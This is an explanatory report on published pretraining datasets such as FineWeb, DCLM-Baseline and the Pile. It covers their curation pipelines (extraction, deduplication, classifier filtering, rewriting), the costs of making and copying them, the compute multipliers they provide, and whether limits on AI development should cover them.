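# Publishing Curated Pretraining Datasets: How Open Data Spreads AI Capability and Whether It Should Be Restricted

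## What pretraining datasets are and how open ones came to be published

A pretraining dataset is the collection of text a language model learns from in the first and largest stage of its training. The companies behind the best-known models assemble these collections themselves and keep them private. Since 2020, though, some non-profits, universities and firms have published finished collections online, free for anyone to download and train on. The practice developed as open science, but it also makes it easier for anyone with the chips to build a capable model, which concerns people who want limits on AI development.

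### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

During pretraining, a model reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this trillions of times. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) reports about 0.29 tokens per byte across its mostly English collection, so a terabyte of text holds very roughly 300 billion tokens.

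What the program nudges are the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Every nudge takes arithmetic, and the usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A simple estimate gives that total:

C = 6ND

Here C is the amount of computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 is a rule of thumb. For each token, making the prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out the correction takes about four more.

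*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) set up a public contest in dataset-building. In its lowest tier, for example, a model with 412 million parameters is trained on 8.2 billion tokens, so C is 6 × 412 million × 8.2 billion, or 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Li and colleagues put the training time at 26 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. The contest uses about 20 tokens per parameter because earlier work at DeepMind had found that ratio close to optimal for a fixed amount of computing.

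*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset from Hugging Face, has enough text to train a model of more than 500 billion parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Training a model of exactly 500 billion parameters would take 10 trillion tokens and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 1.5 million times the compute in the worked case and, at the same pace, roughly 39 million H100-hours. Anyone can download the dataset, but very few organisations have the chips for a training run of that size.

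In the formula, D counts tokens but doesn't measure their quality. Training on a trillion tokens of spam takes as much compute as training on a trillion tokens of textbooks, but it produces a different model. Most public datasets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages that has been running since 2007, and much of it is menus, advertising, gibberish and repetition. To make a curated dataset, someone extracts the text, filters it, removes the duplicates and mixes the result so that a model can train on it without further processing. Penedo and colleagues write that these choices can have a "huge impact" on what the finished model can do.

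### Why data is unlike chips

A model's capability depends on the amount of computing, the training methods, and the data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar division, sorting the things a regulator might act on into data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. The first three are inputs to capability, while deployment comes after the model exists.

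Their list of open problems also shows how differently a regulator can treat compute and data. Under compute, they list ways to verify where a chip is, make hardware tamper-proof, and enforce limits on use. Under data, they list ways to spot problematic text, verify what a developer trained on, and stop people from extracting training data from a model. They don't list any way to find out how many copies of a dataset exist or who holds them.

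A pretraining dataset is a set of files that any number of laboratories can copy and train on at the same time, which makes it what economists call a non-rival good. *Fineweb-2*, Hugging Face's follow-up in over 1,000 languages, is roughly 8 terabytes of compressed text. It fits on a single large hard drive and takes about 18 hours to download over a one-gigabit line. Nearly all the cost lies in making the first copy, and whoever publishes that copy has paid the cost for everyone else. A chip, by contrast, sits in one building, draws power, works on one owner's jobs, and comes from a supply chain with few manufacturers, so a regulator can count chips, at least in principle.

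Curation also makes the data easier to copy by reducing its size. The raw pool that Li and colleagues extracted from Common Crawl is 370 terabytes compressed and would take about a month to download on the same connection.

### How developers stopped describing their data

Leading developers did not usually release their training text, but they used to describe it. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a scrape of web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 "karma", Reddit's approval score. OpenAI published that description but not the text. Within the year, two outsiders, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built an imitation from the description and released it as OpenWebText. In the 2020 GPT-3 paper, OpenAI still described how it had filtered Common Crawl with a classifier trained on WebText, Wikipedia and books, and had then removed near-duplicates.

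After that, developers described their datasets in less detail. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not explain how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Meta reduced its disclosure more gradually. Its report on the first Llama model named the sources and the share of each, but its later reports gave only broad categories. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored such reports on 24 disclosure criteria taken from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-run audit. Llama 1 met 10 of them, Llama 2 met 6 and Llama 3.1 met 8. The score partly recovered mainly because Meta explained more fully how it processed the text. The score for disclosing where the text came from fell from 2 to 1 to 0 across the three models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over its releases.

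One explanation for this secrecy, from Penedo and colleagues, is that developers guard their curation methods as trade secrets. EleutherAI, the non-profit that started the open releases, puts more weight on copyright. Its paper *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) argues that dozens of lawsuits changed little about how developers source text but made them far less willing to talk about it. EleutherAI says researchers at some companies told it this. That testimony is second-hand, and EleutherAI has a stake in the argument. Both explanations could hold, since a developer with a good curation method and a pending lawsuit has two reasons to keep quiet, and it would be hard to tell from outside which was decisive.

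### What the open projects wanted

Gao and colleagues built the Pile because they expected demand for good text to keep growing and thought a model would learn more from a varied mixture than from web pages alone. They combined 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, computer code, patents, the Enron company's e-mails, and a large set of books copied from a private file-sharing site. EleutherAI was already training a model, GPT-Neo, on the Pile, and described it as the first large language model whose creators had also released the training data.

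EleutherAI's 2025 statement argues that without the training text, nobody can properly study what models memorize, where their biases come from or how curation changes them. A shared corpus also lets researchers compare two model designs on identical data and check whether test questions leaked into training. Li and colleagues similarly complained that researchers kept proposing ways to clean data but tested them on models that also differed in other respects, so nobody could tell which cleaning method worked.

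Other publishers say more directly that they want to help people build models. Penedo and colleagues wanted to narrow the gap between what companies know and what the public knows, and they describe FineWeb as something people can use to train strong models. NVIDIA, which sells chips for training models, announced its Nemotron-CC dataset as a way to "enable the wider community to train highly accurate LLMs". Others wanted to show that a usable dataset can be made without text whose copyright status is disputed. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) gathers about two trillion tokens of uncopyrighted or permissively licensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), EleutherAI's successor to the Pile, draws on 30 openly licensed sources.

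These projects aimed to understand models and to enable more people to make them. The same files let a graduate student test a theory of memorization and a company begin a training run, so publishers cannot enable one use without the other.

Developers are still publishing pretraining datasets. In September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi released its K2 Horizon models with their training data, which is divided into five repositories, according to the page for IFM's *Pretrain-Behaviors*. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that the European Union co-funds, has since published most of the data used to train its first model, according to its *Prelude 9B*. The data for the final phase of training is still to come. The table lists these releases alongside the main earlier ones.

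| Dataset | Year | Publisher | Size | Drawn from | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen | about 40 GB | pages linked from Reddit | CC0, for the packaging |
| The Pile | 2020 | EleutherAI | 825 GiB | 22 sources | none for the whole |
| RedPajama | 2023 | Together | 1.2 trillion tokens; version 2, 30 trillion | Common Crawl, code, books, Wikipedia; version 2, Common Crawl only | terms of each source |
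| Dolma | 2023 | Allen Institute for AI | 3 trillion tokens | Common Crawl, code, papers, books | ODC-By |
| FineWeb | 2024 | Hugging Face | 15 trillion tokens | 96 Common Crawl snapshots | ODC-By |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | DataComp-LM team | about 4 trillion tokens | Common Crawl before 2023 | CC BY 4.0 |
| Common Corpus | 2024 | PleIAs | 2 trillion tokens | public-domain and permissively licensed text | open, varies by document |
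| Nemotron-CC | 2025 | NVIDIA | 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic | Common Crawl | Common Crawl terms of use |
| Ultra-FineWeb | 2025 | OpenBMB | 1 trillion English and 120 billion Chinese tokens | FineWeb and Chinese FineWeb | Apache 2.0 |
| Common Pile v0.1 | 2025 | EleutherAI and partners | 8 TB | 30 sources | open or public domain, varies by document |
| Dolma 3 | 2025 | Allen Institute for AI | about 6 trillion tokens | Common Crawl, PDFs, code | ODC-By |
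| K2 Horizon data | 2026 | IFM | five repositories | web text, code, mathematics, reasoning | none named in the launch announcement |
| Prelude 9B data | 2026 | OpenEuroLLM | about 10 trillion tokens | DCLM, Nemotron-CC and other public sets, 35 languages | Apache 2.0 |

The licences are permissive. ODC-By and CC BY require little beyond crediting the publisher, and Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that permits commercial use. None of them settles who owns the copyright in the underlying web pages, because a publisher can only license what it owns. The publishers measure size with different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), so small differences between rows are not meaningful.

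The rows also overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC all draw on the same archive, Ultra-FineWeb is a selection from FineWeb, and Prelude's mixture reuses several of the others. A better estimate comes from Marin, a project that trains models in the open. For one large run, the team pooled 152 open datasets and got 25.25 trillion tokens, of which about 2.1 trillion were duplicates (Held 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). By comparison, NVIDIA says recent Llama models were trained on 15 trillion. Most of Marin's tokens came from a handful of laboratories, so most of the public supply depends on the decisions of a few publishers.

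### Open weights and full openness

People often call a model "open" when they mean only that they can download it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, also called weights. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the training code and training data. The standard in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of Swiss public models, also includes the training recipe and the values behind the project.

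Fully open releases disclose much more than open-weight ones. In Islam and Zaman's audit, 14 fully open releases met an average of 16.07 of the 24 disclosure criteria, while 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.19. Every fully open release scored higher than every open-weight one. Islam and Zaman point out that part of this gap comes from their method, because they grouped the models partly by whether code and data were available and then gave points for the same thing. Of the developers' reports on the 27 open-weight releases, 23 stated how much text was used for training, but only one met the criterion for naming the public datasets used.

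Fully open models are the minority, and *Apertus 1.5* acknowledges that they are getting rarer and still trail open-weight models in capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none supplied the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. K2 Horizon, whose largest model has 375 billion parameters, came out a few weeks later. MBZUAI (2026), the university that houses IFM, says K2 Horizon can compete with leading open-weight models, though this is the publisher's own claim. In Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, IFM's founder, Eric Xing, said he wanted policymakers to see that openness and performance can go together.

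Published weights and published data raise different concerns for anyone considering restrictions. Weights are a finished model. People can adapt it, but most of its ability is already there at release, and newer models will overtake it. A dataset provides no ability until someone trains a model on it, and that model's ability depends on the size of the training run and the methods available at the time, so text that trained a modest model in 2024 can be used to train a much larger one in 2027.

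Proposals to limit AI, including draft international agreements, tend to start from chips and FLOP, which a regulator can hope to count. A published dataset changes how capable a model a given C can produce, for everyone at once, without changing N or C. Its publishers have also followed good scientific practice by documenting their methods, running controlled experiments and sharing the materials so that others could check the results. Is publishing such a dataset ordinary scientific publication, or the release of an input that an agreement limiting AI should cover?

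## What is handed over when a curated dataset is published

Hugging Face released the FineWeb text along with the code that produced it, the small models trained to compare methods, and a long account of what had failed. Each part saves a recipient different work, and how much it saves depends on what the curation pipeline does to a web page.

### From Common Crawl to FineWeb

Common Crawl's software visits web pages and stores their HTML, the code that a browser turns into a readable page. The April 2024 crawl covers 2.7 billion pages and 386 tebibytes of HTML, according to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's web report accompanying the FineWeb paper. Penedo and colleagues processed 96 crawls from 2013 to 2024.

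The FineWeb team first had to extract the text from the HTML, which mixes the article with menus, cookie notices and footers. Common Crawl offers a text-only version of each crawl, and many earlier datasets started from it. The FineWeb team instead ran trafilatura, an open-source extraction program, on the HTML. To compare the two methods, they processed one 2019 crawl both ways. Common Crawl's version gave about 254 billion tokens and trafilatura's about 200 billion, but the model trained on the larger set was worse, and many of the extra tokens came from menus and other text outside the article. Extraction is one of the most expensive steps, and Hugging Face suggests that a team with little money could reasonably start from Common Crawl's text-only version.

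The text then goes through some basic filters. One checks each page's address against a blocklist of adult sites. Another uses fastText, a lightweight text-classification program, to keep only pages that are probably in English. Others discard pages with statistical signs of junk, such as heavy repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remain. Penedo and colleagues give no token count for the text before these filters, but Li and colleagues applied similar rules to their own Common Crawl text for DCLM and kept about a fifth of the documents.

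After deduplication, 20 trillion tokens remain. The team then applied rules from C4, a 2019 Google dataset, that remove things like placeholder text and cookie-policy lines. These removed about 7% of tokens in a test on the 2019 crawl. The team left out C4's strictest rule, which deletes every line that doesn't end in punctuation, because it removed around 30% of tokens by itself. Instead, they wrote three milder filters, which discard pages with few punctuated lines, many duplicated lines or many very short lines. Together these removed about 22%. Removing 7% and then 22% from 20 trillion leaves 14.5 trillion, close to the 15 trillion that Penedo and colleagues report for the finished dataset.

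Before release, a pattern-matching script masks e-mail addresses and public IP addresses. The paper describes no step for names, phone numbers or home addresses.

### Why deduplicating each crawl separately worked better

Many web pages are near-copies of others. To find them, Penedo and colleagues used a technique called MinHash. The program splits each document into overlapping runs of five words, passes every run through a hash function (a formula that turns text into a number) and keeps the smallest number. If two documents have a fraction s of their runs in common, they get the same smallest number with probability s. The team did this with 112 hash functions, sorted the results into 14 buckets of eight, and treated two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one bucket. The probability of that is

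P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

If two documents are 70% alike, the program has a 56% chance of catching them as duplicates. The chance rises to 77% if they are 75% alike and 98.8% if they are 85% alike. The program therefore catches close copies almost every time but misses many looser ones.

At first the team deduplicated all 96 crawls together, starting with the newest and deleting from each older crawl anything that matched a newer one. That left only 4 trillion of the 36 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them scored hardly better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated. When the team deduplicated each crawl separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens and the resulting model scored clearly higher.

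To find out why, they looked at a crawl from late 2013, from which the first method had removed about 90% of the data. They trained one model on the roughly 31 billion tokens that remained and another on the discarded text, after removing duplicates. The model trained on the discarded text was better. In the samples the team read, the text that the method had kept contained more advertising, more incoherent lists of keywords and worse formatting.

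The likely explanation is that good pages tend to stay online. Later crawls pick them up again, so global deduplication deletes them from the older crawl and leaves text that never reappeared, much of it junk. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and deduplicating within each crawl already removes those clusters. A page that appears once in every crawl has fewer than a hundred copies, and deleting those copies seems to do harm.

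They tested this with models trained on 350 billion tokens, a small part of the dataset. They also simulated an extreme case with 100 identical crawls, in which a sample of that size would repeat many pages up to eight times. A model trained on all 100 crawls would process each page 100 times. The experiments don't show whether that much repetition would hurt a very large training run.

### Classifiers that pick out the best pages

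FineWeb's filters mostly check the form of a page, so they pass a well-punctuated press release as well as a good explanation of photosynthesis. To select by content, Penedo and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in school teaching. Rating all of FineWeb this way would have taken an enormous amount of computing, so they used 410,000 of the ratings to train a small classifier to predict the large model's scores. The classifier takes as input an embedding, a list of numbers that another small model produces to represent what a text is about.

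Hugging Face tested the classifier on the other 50,000 pages to see whether it could pick out those Llama had rated 3 or higher. Its F1 score, which falls when a classifier picks wrong pages or misses right ones, was 82%. Llama's ratings determined which pages were right, and the test used no human ratings. Running the classifier over the whole dataset took 6,000 H100-hours. The filtering removed 92% of FineWeb and left the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Hugging Face also published a looser selection of 5.4 trillion tokens, made with a cutoff of 2. The stricter selection has more about topics such as education and history and less about business, entertainment and travel.

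Li and colleagues used a cheaper method to build DCLM-Baseline. They started with a raw pool of 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens. Rules modelled on those of RefinedWeb, an earlier open dataset, left 19.9% of the documents, and deduplication left 13.7%. A fastText classifier then kept the top tenth of these, which is 1.4% of the original pool and about 3.8 trillion tokens. Removing the remaining near-duplicates would leave only about 1 trillion. The pipeline has no step for removing personal data.

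This classifier looks at little besides the words and word pairs in a document. Li and colleagues trained it to recognise text that resembles either OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers written largely by models, or posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier beat six other methods, including one that asked a language model to judge each document. Human judgements of quality were of limited use. Depending on the choice of examples and settings, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ranged from 35% to 44%. Much of what the team learned from its experiments is therefore which two collections to imitate, and anyone can pass that on in a sentence.

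### Pipelines that rewrite the text

More recent pipelines also use models to rewrite pages. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, for example, contains nearly two trillion rewritten tokens. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared the main rewriting methods. They gave a model a web page and a short instruction, such as to turn the page into a tutorial, a list of questions and answers, a table, or a maths problem with a worked solution. They then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each, normally half rewritten and half original, and compared the models' scores.

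The instruction given to the rewriting model mattered most. The model's size mattered little above about a billion parameters. For the maths instruction, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 produced no better training text than the 1-billion version. Following the instruction faithfully didn't help much. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, Alibaba's Qwen 3 always gave both a problem and a solution, while Hugging Face's SmolLM2 completed the solution only 68% of the time, yet SmolLM2's text trained better models. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's text. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen's 10,000 outputs opened with the same word.

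Rewritten text works best when mixed with ordinary web text, and models trained on it alone scored lower than models trained on a mixture. Rewriting also makes poor pages useful, since models trained on good pages and rewritten bad ones scored higher than models trained on good pages alone. A raw pool is therefore more valuable than it was in 2024, because developers can now train on text that an older pipeline would have thrown away.

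Niklaus and colleagues used these results to make FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens rewritten from FineWeb by SmolLM2. Generating it took about 14,700 H100-hours, or roughly six days on the 100 chips they used. By their comparison, generating 400 billion tokens for an earlier dataset, REWIRE, took about 352,000 H100-hours with a much larger model.

Other groups start from less text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a public dataset built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Niklaus and colleagues put its size at 80 billion tokens, which would be about 1.4 million per article. Its makers report that it beats filtered web text for the same amount of computing, but in Niklaus and colleagues' comparison it scored below both DCLM-Baseline and the best part of FineWeb. That comparison may understate SYNTH's value because it tested early pretraining, and SYNTH's makers designed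 it to replace later stages of training too. For now, the claim that it beats web text rests mainly on their own results.

Small teams can also do this work. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that the developers of Tucano 2, a family of Portuguese models, generated 9.3 billion tokens in four months with 16 A40s, an older and weaker data-centre chip.

### What a release can contain

The table lists the parts of a release. Few publishers provide all of them.

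| Part | Example | What it spares the recipient | What someone would need to rebuild it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | DCLM's pool, 240 trillion tokens | Fetching Common Crawl's HTML and extracting the text | Common Crawl, an extraction program and a lot of processing |
| Finished text | FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens | The whole pipeline | The raw pages, the code and any classifier |
| Pipeline code | The FineWeb processing script | Working out the order and settings of the steps | The documentation and some guesswork |
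| Ratings and classifier | Llama's ratings and the FineWeb-Edu classifier | Rating pages and training a classifier | The ratings, or a comparison of the text before and after filtering |
| Rewriting instructions | FinePhrase's four prompts | Testing many prompts to find good ones | A description of the output format, for a close imitation |
| Ablation results and models | Over 70 FineWeb test models | Repeating the experiments, including the failures | The same experiments again |
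| Documentation | Papers and datasheets | Finding out the reasons for each choice and the known flaws | The code, in part, though it rarely gives reasons |

The finished text reveals more of the method than it may seem to. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are both public, so anyone can see which pages the classifier kept and which it rejected. Those pages are a very large set of labelled examples, and a recipient could train a similar classifier on them even if Hugging Face had never released its own.

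Each row of FineWeb records the page's web address, the crawl it came from and the archive file that holds it. A publisher could release only those columns, without the text, and recipients could fetch the pages from Common Crawl for as long as it hosts them. This works for selected text but not for rewritten text, which isn't on the web until someone publishes it. A recipient with the prompts and the same rewriting model could make something equivalent to FinePhrase, though probably not identical word for word.

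Code settles questions that a written description leaves open. The main text of the FineWeb paper puts deduplication before the C4 filters, but the datasheet at the back puts it after them. Without the script to check, a reader would have to guess which order the team used.

The documentation that comes with a dataset can help a recipient avoid a bad training run. FineWeb's datasheet, for example, warns that the filters have probably removed most computer code and advises users to add code from other sources.

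### The cost of making a dataset and of copying it

Most of the reported computing went into ablations, experiments that change one thing and keep the rest the same. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models this way and estimate the total at 80,000 H100-hours. Hugging Face's web report describes another 192 models, two for each crawl. Training them took over 60,000 hours, which the estimate apparently doesn't include. With the 6,000 hours for the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the total is about 146,000 hours.

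DCLM took more computing. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments and estimate that the whole project used about a million H100-hours, of which they tracked 772,000. Their best-known model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. At the speed they report for the largest tier of their contest, that run would have taken about 69,000 H100-hours. The great majority of the computing therefore went to other work, presumably mostly to finding out which data to use.

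These figures leave out the ordinary processors that do the extraction and deduplication. Hugging Face used thousands of processor cores for this work. Labour is harder to estimate because author lists are almost the only guide. The FineWeb paper has eight authors, and the DCLM paper has 59 from 23 institutions.

If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 146,000 hours behind FineWeb would cost roughly $290,000, and the million hours behind DCLM would cost about $2 million. A recipient needs some bandwidth and a few large hard drives. FineWeb is 44 terabytes, which would take about four days to download over the one-gigabit line used in earlier examples.

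How much that saving matters depends on the recipient. At the pace of DCLM's largest tier, the 500-billion-parameter training run described earlier would take about 20 million H100-hours, so a million hours of curation would add about 5% to the total compute. The earlier figure of 39 million hours assumed the slower pace of the smallest tier. A university group with a few dozen chips could not feasibly spend a million hours on curation. A company that can afford the larger run could also pay for its own curation, so downloading the dataset mainly saves it the time and skill of the people who would have done the experiments.

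### The text and the recipe are separate disclosures

FineWeb borrowed methods from datasets that its makers had never seen. Its filters for quality and repetition come from MassiveText, the private dataset behind DeepMind's Gopher model. Penedo and colleagues could use them because DeepMind had described the rules and their thresholds in a technical report. The idea for FineWeb-Edu came from less detailed disclosures. Microsoft mentioned in its Phi-3 paper that it had filtered web pages by "educational level", and Meta wrote that it had used Llama 2 to help build the quality classifiers for Llama 3. Neither company released its classifier or its filtered text, but Hugging Face built a public equivalent.

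People also use the text without needing the recipe. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean developer SKT updated the English web text for its A.X K2 model mainly by switching to a newer release of Nemotron-CC, and added more languages from FineWeb2. SKT had its own pipeline for other material, but NVIDIA and Hugging Face had already done most of the curation for these portions.

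Some releases fall between the two. For the second version of RedPajama, Together published text from 84 crawls with no quality filtering or deduplication, but labelled each document with more than 40 quality measures. Recipients can use these measures to decide which documents to discard.

A rule against distributing large text collections would therefore still let anyone publish the recipe, meaning the filters, thresholds and training examples, and a reader with enough processors could apply it to Common Crawl. For FineWeb, that reader would avoid about 140,000 H100-hours of experiments but would still have to do the extraction, filtering and deduplication. A rule against publishing recipes would still let developers train on finished datasets, which they can do without knowing how the data was made. Covering both would mean restricting ordinary method sections in papers as well as files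 of many terabytes. The method sections are much harder to police, and the most valuable part of the FinePhrase recipe, for example, is a set of four short prompts.

FineWeb's text also goes out of date sooner than its code. The text contains nothing written after the last crawl, but the code can process later ones. Hugging Face planned from the start to add new crawls and apply what it had learned to other languages.

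### How publishing model weights compares

Someone who downloads only the DCLM dataset would need about 69,000 H100-hours, as estimated above, to train an equivalent of DCLM's 7-billion-parameter model, whereas they could download that model's weights and use it the same day. But with the dataset they could choose the size and design of the model and mix in other text.

It is also much easier to train a model on a dataset than to reconstruct the dataset from the model's weights. Someone with DCLM-Baseline, the training code and enough chips could produce a model much like the one Li and colleagues trained. People can sometimes extract passages that a model has memorised, but they can't recover the trillions of tokens it was trained on. That is why Meta could publish the Llama 3 weights and still keep the training data private.

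People now also use model weights to make datasets. Penedo and colleagues used Llama 3 to rate pages, Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to rewrite them, and SKT generated some of its new training text with what it calls "stronger open-source models". Policymakers who deal with datasets and weights separately could easily miss that anyone who can download a suitable model can use it to make new pretraining text. Restricting only the most capable models wouldn't prevent this, because the model that produced FinePhrase has only 1.7 billion parameters.

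## How much capability a better public dataset gives

A developer who switches to a better dataset can reach the same test score with less compute. Researchers express this reduction as a compute multiplier. If a model needs 10²² FLOP to reach some score on an old dataset and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach it on a new one, the new dataset has a multiplier of 5. Published figures for curated web datasets mostly fall between 2 and 12. Much of that spread comes from differences in what people compared, which tests they used and how large their models were.

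### Reading a multiplier off two curves

To measure a multiplier properly, a team trains a series of models on the old dataset with increasing amounts of computing, then does the same with the new dataset and keeps everything else fixed. Plotting score against FLOP gives two curves. The team picks a score, draws a horizontal line at that height and notes where it crosses each curve:

M(s) = C_old(s) / C_new(s)

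Here s is the chosen score, and C_old(s) and C_new(s) are the FLOP at which models trained on each dataset reach it.

These charts usually have a logarithmic compute axis, on which every step to the right multiplies the FLOP by the same amount. If the curves are parallel on that axis, M is the same at every score, so an experiment with small models gives the correct M for large ones. If the new dataset's curve is steeper, M grows with scale. If the curves converge, M shrinks towards 1, and an experiment with small models overestimates M for large ones.

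A multiplier also depends on the baseline. A dataset might have a multiplier of 10 over the text people used in 2019 but only 1.5 over last year's best release, and a developer who already has that release gains only a factor of 1.5.

Scores rise slowly with compute, so a multiplier of 2 doesn't make a model twice as good. Li and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 0.14 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline and another on 0.28 trillion, which takes twice the FLOP. On their core set of 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, the score rose from 44.1 to 48.9, so a multiplier of 2 was worth about five points at that model size.

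### DCLM against Llama

The best-known claim about a public dataset dates from 2024. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline, and it got 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B got 66%. The DCLM model had used 6.6 times less computing, which is easy to check with C = 6ND:

DCLM model: 6 × 7 billion × 2.6 trillion = 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

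The 6.6 figure is probably too high as an estimate of what the data alone contributed, and it isn't a strict compute multiplier, because the models differed in more than their data. Meta used about 1,900 tokens per parameter and the DCLM team about 370. Both are far above the ratio that gives the best score for a fixed amount of training compute, which is about 20. Developers often accept that inefficiency because a small model takes less compute to run after training. Meta exceeded the ratio by more, so some of its extra training compute would have improved the score little on any dataset. The DCLM team also finished training on a mixture with 30% mathematics text, and they say their model is weaker than its competitors at code and maths, which MMLU barely tests.

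Llama 2 7B is a better comparison because it is the same size as the DCLM model. The DCLM team trained their model on 0.28 trillion tokens, a seventh of the 2 trillion Meta used. It scored 50.8% on MMLU, against 45.8% for Llama 2. The two were about level on the 22 core tasks, where the DCLM model averaged 48.9 and Llama 2 averaged 49.2. Across all 53 tasks in the suite, the DCLM model averaged 31.8 and Llama 2 averaged 34.1. The multiplier on training tokens is therefore above 7 on MMLU, about 7 on the core tasks and below 7 on the full suite.

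A model could also score high on MMLU because its training text contained the exam questions. Li and colleagues removed the passages that matched MMLU questions and trained a new model. It scored 52.7%, compared with 51.8% for the model trained on the unaltered text, so leaked questions don't seem to explain the gain.

The cleanest comparison comes from the contest, where every entrant uses the same training recipe. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens scored 34.2 on the core tasks with C4, 35.3 with RedPajama and 36.9 with RefinedWeb. Applying the fastText classifier to RefinedWeb-style text raised the score to 41.0, a larger gain than the 2.7 points separating the three older datasets.

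### FineWeb-Edu

Penedo and colleagues also changed only the data. They trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, using about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP per model. Switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the model trained on FineWeb took all 350 billion to reach 33%. Because the models are the same size, the ratio of tokens is also the ratio of training FLOP, so FineWeb-Edu's compute multiplier over FineWeb is about 9. Its multiplier over the next-best public dataset on this exam, the web portion of a collection called Matrix, is about 8, since the model trained on Matrix took about 300 billion tokens to reach a similar score.

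The multiplier of 9 holds for school-style exam questions like those in MMLU and ARC, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier picks out text suited to school teaching. On the average of all the tests the team used, FineWeb-Edu raised the score by only about 2%. The FineWeb model was better at predicting text from Reddit, Twitter and ordinary web pages, while the FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code.

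DCLM-Baseline seems to be even better than FineWeb-Edu. In tests by Li and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 0.14 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline beat one trained on 0.28 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu on MMLU, the core tasks and the full suite. That implies a multiplier of at least 2 between two datasets published in the same year, although the team that built DCLM-Baseline ran the comparison.

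### Six years of datasets and model recipes

Patel and Han's experiment, published in September 2026, covers a longer period and compares improvements in data with improvements in models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public dataset and a published model recipe, meaning the architecture, training method and settings. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb, and the recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They then paired every recipe with every dataset, giving 49 combinations.

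Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, all with the same tokenizer. For each pairing of recipe and dataset, they looked for the best split between parameters and tokens and tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters. They compared the models on OLMES, a combination of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because comparing how well the models predicted a fixed sample of text would have favoured those trained on the dataset most like the sample.

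At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data gave a multiplier of 12.0, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe gave 3.7. Over six years, these work out to average annual multipliers of 1.51 for data and 1.24 for recipes.

Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect accounts for 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. They measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15, whereas multiplying the separate gains from data and recipe would give 12.0 × 3.7, or 44. The effects on scores can still be additive, because gaining a point takes more computing on some parts of the curve than on others. Taken at face value, the joint figure means that the newer recipe raised the multiplier by only about 25% for a developer who already had the 2025 data.

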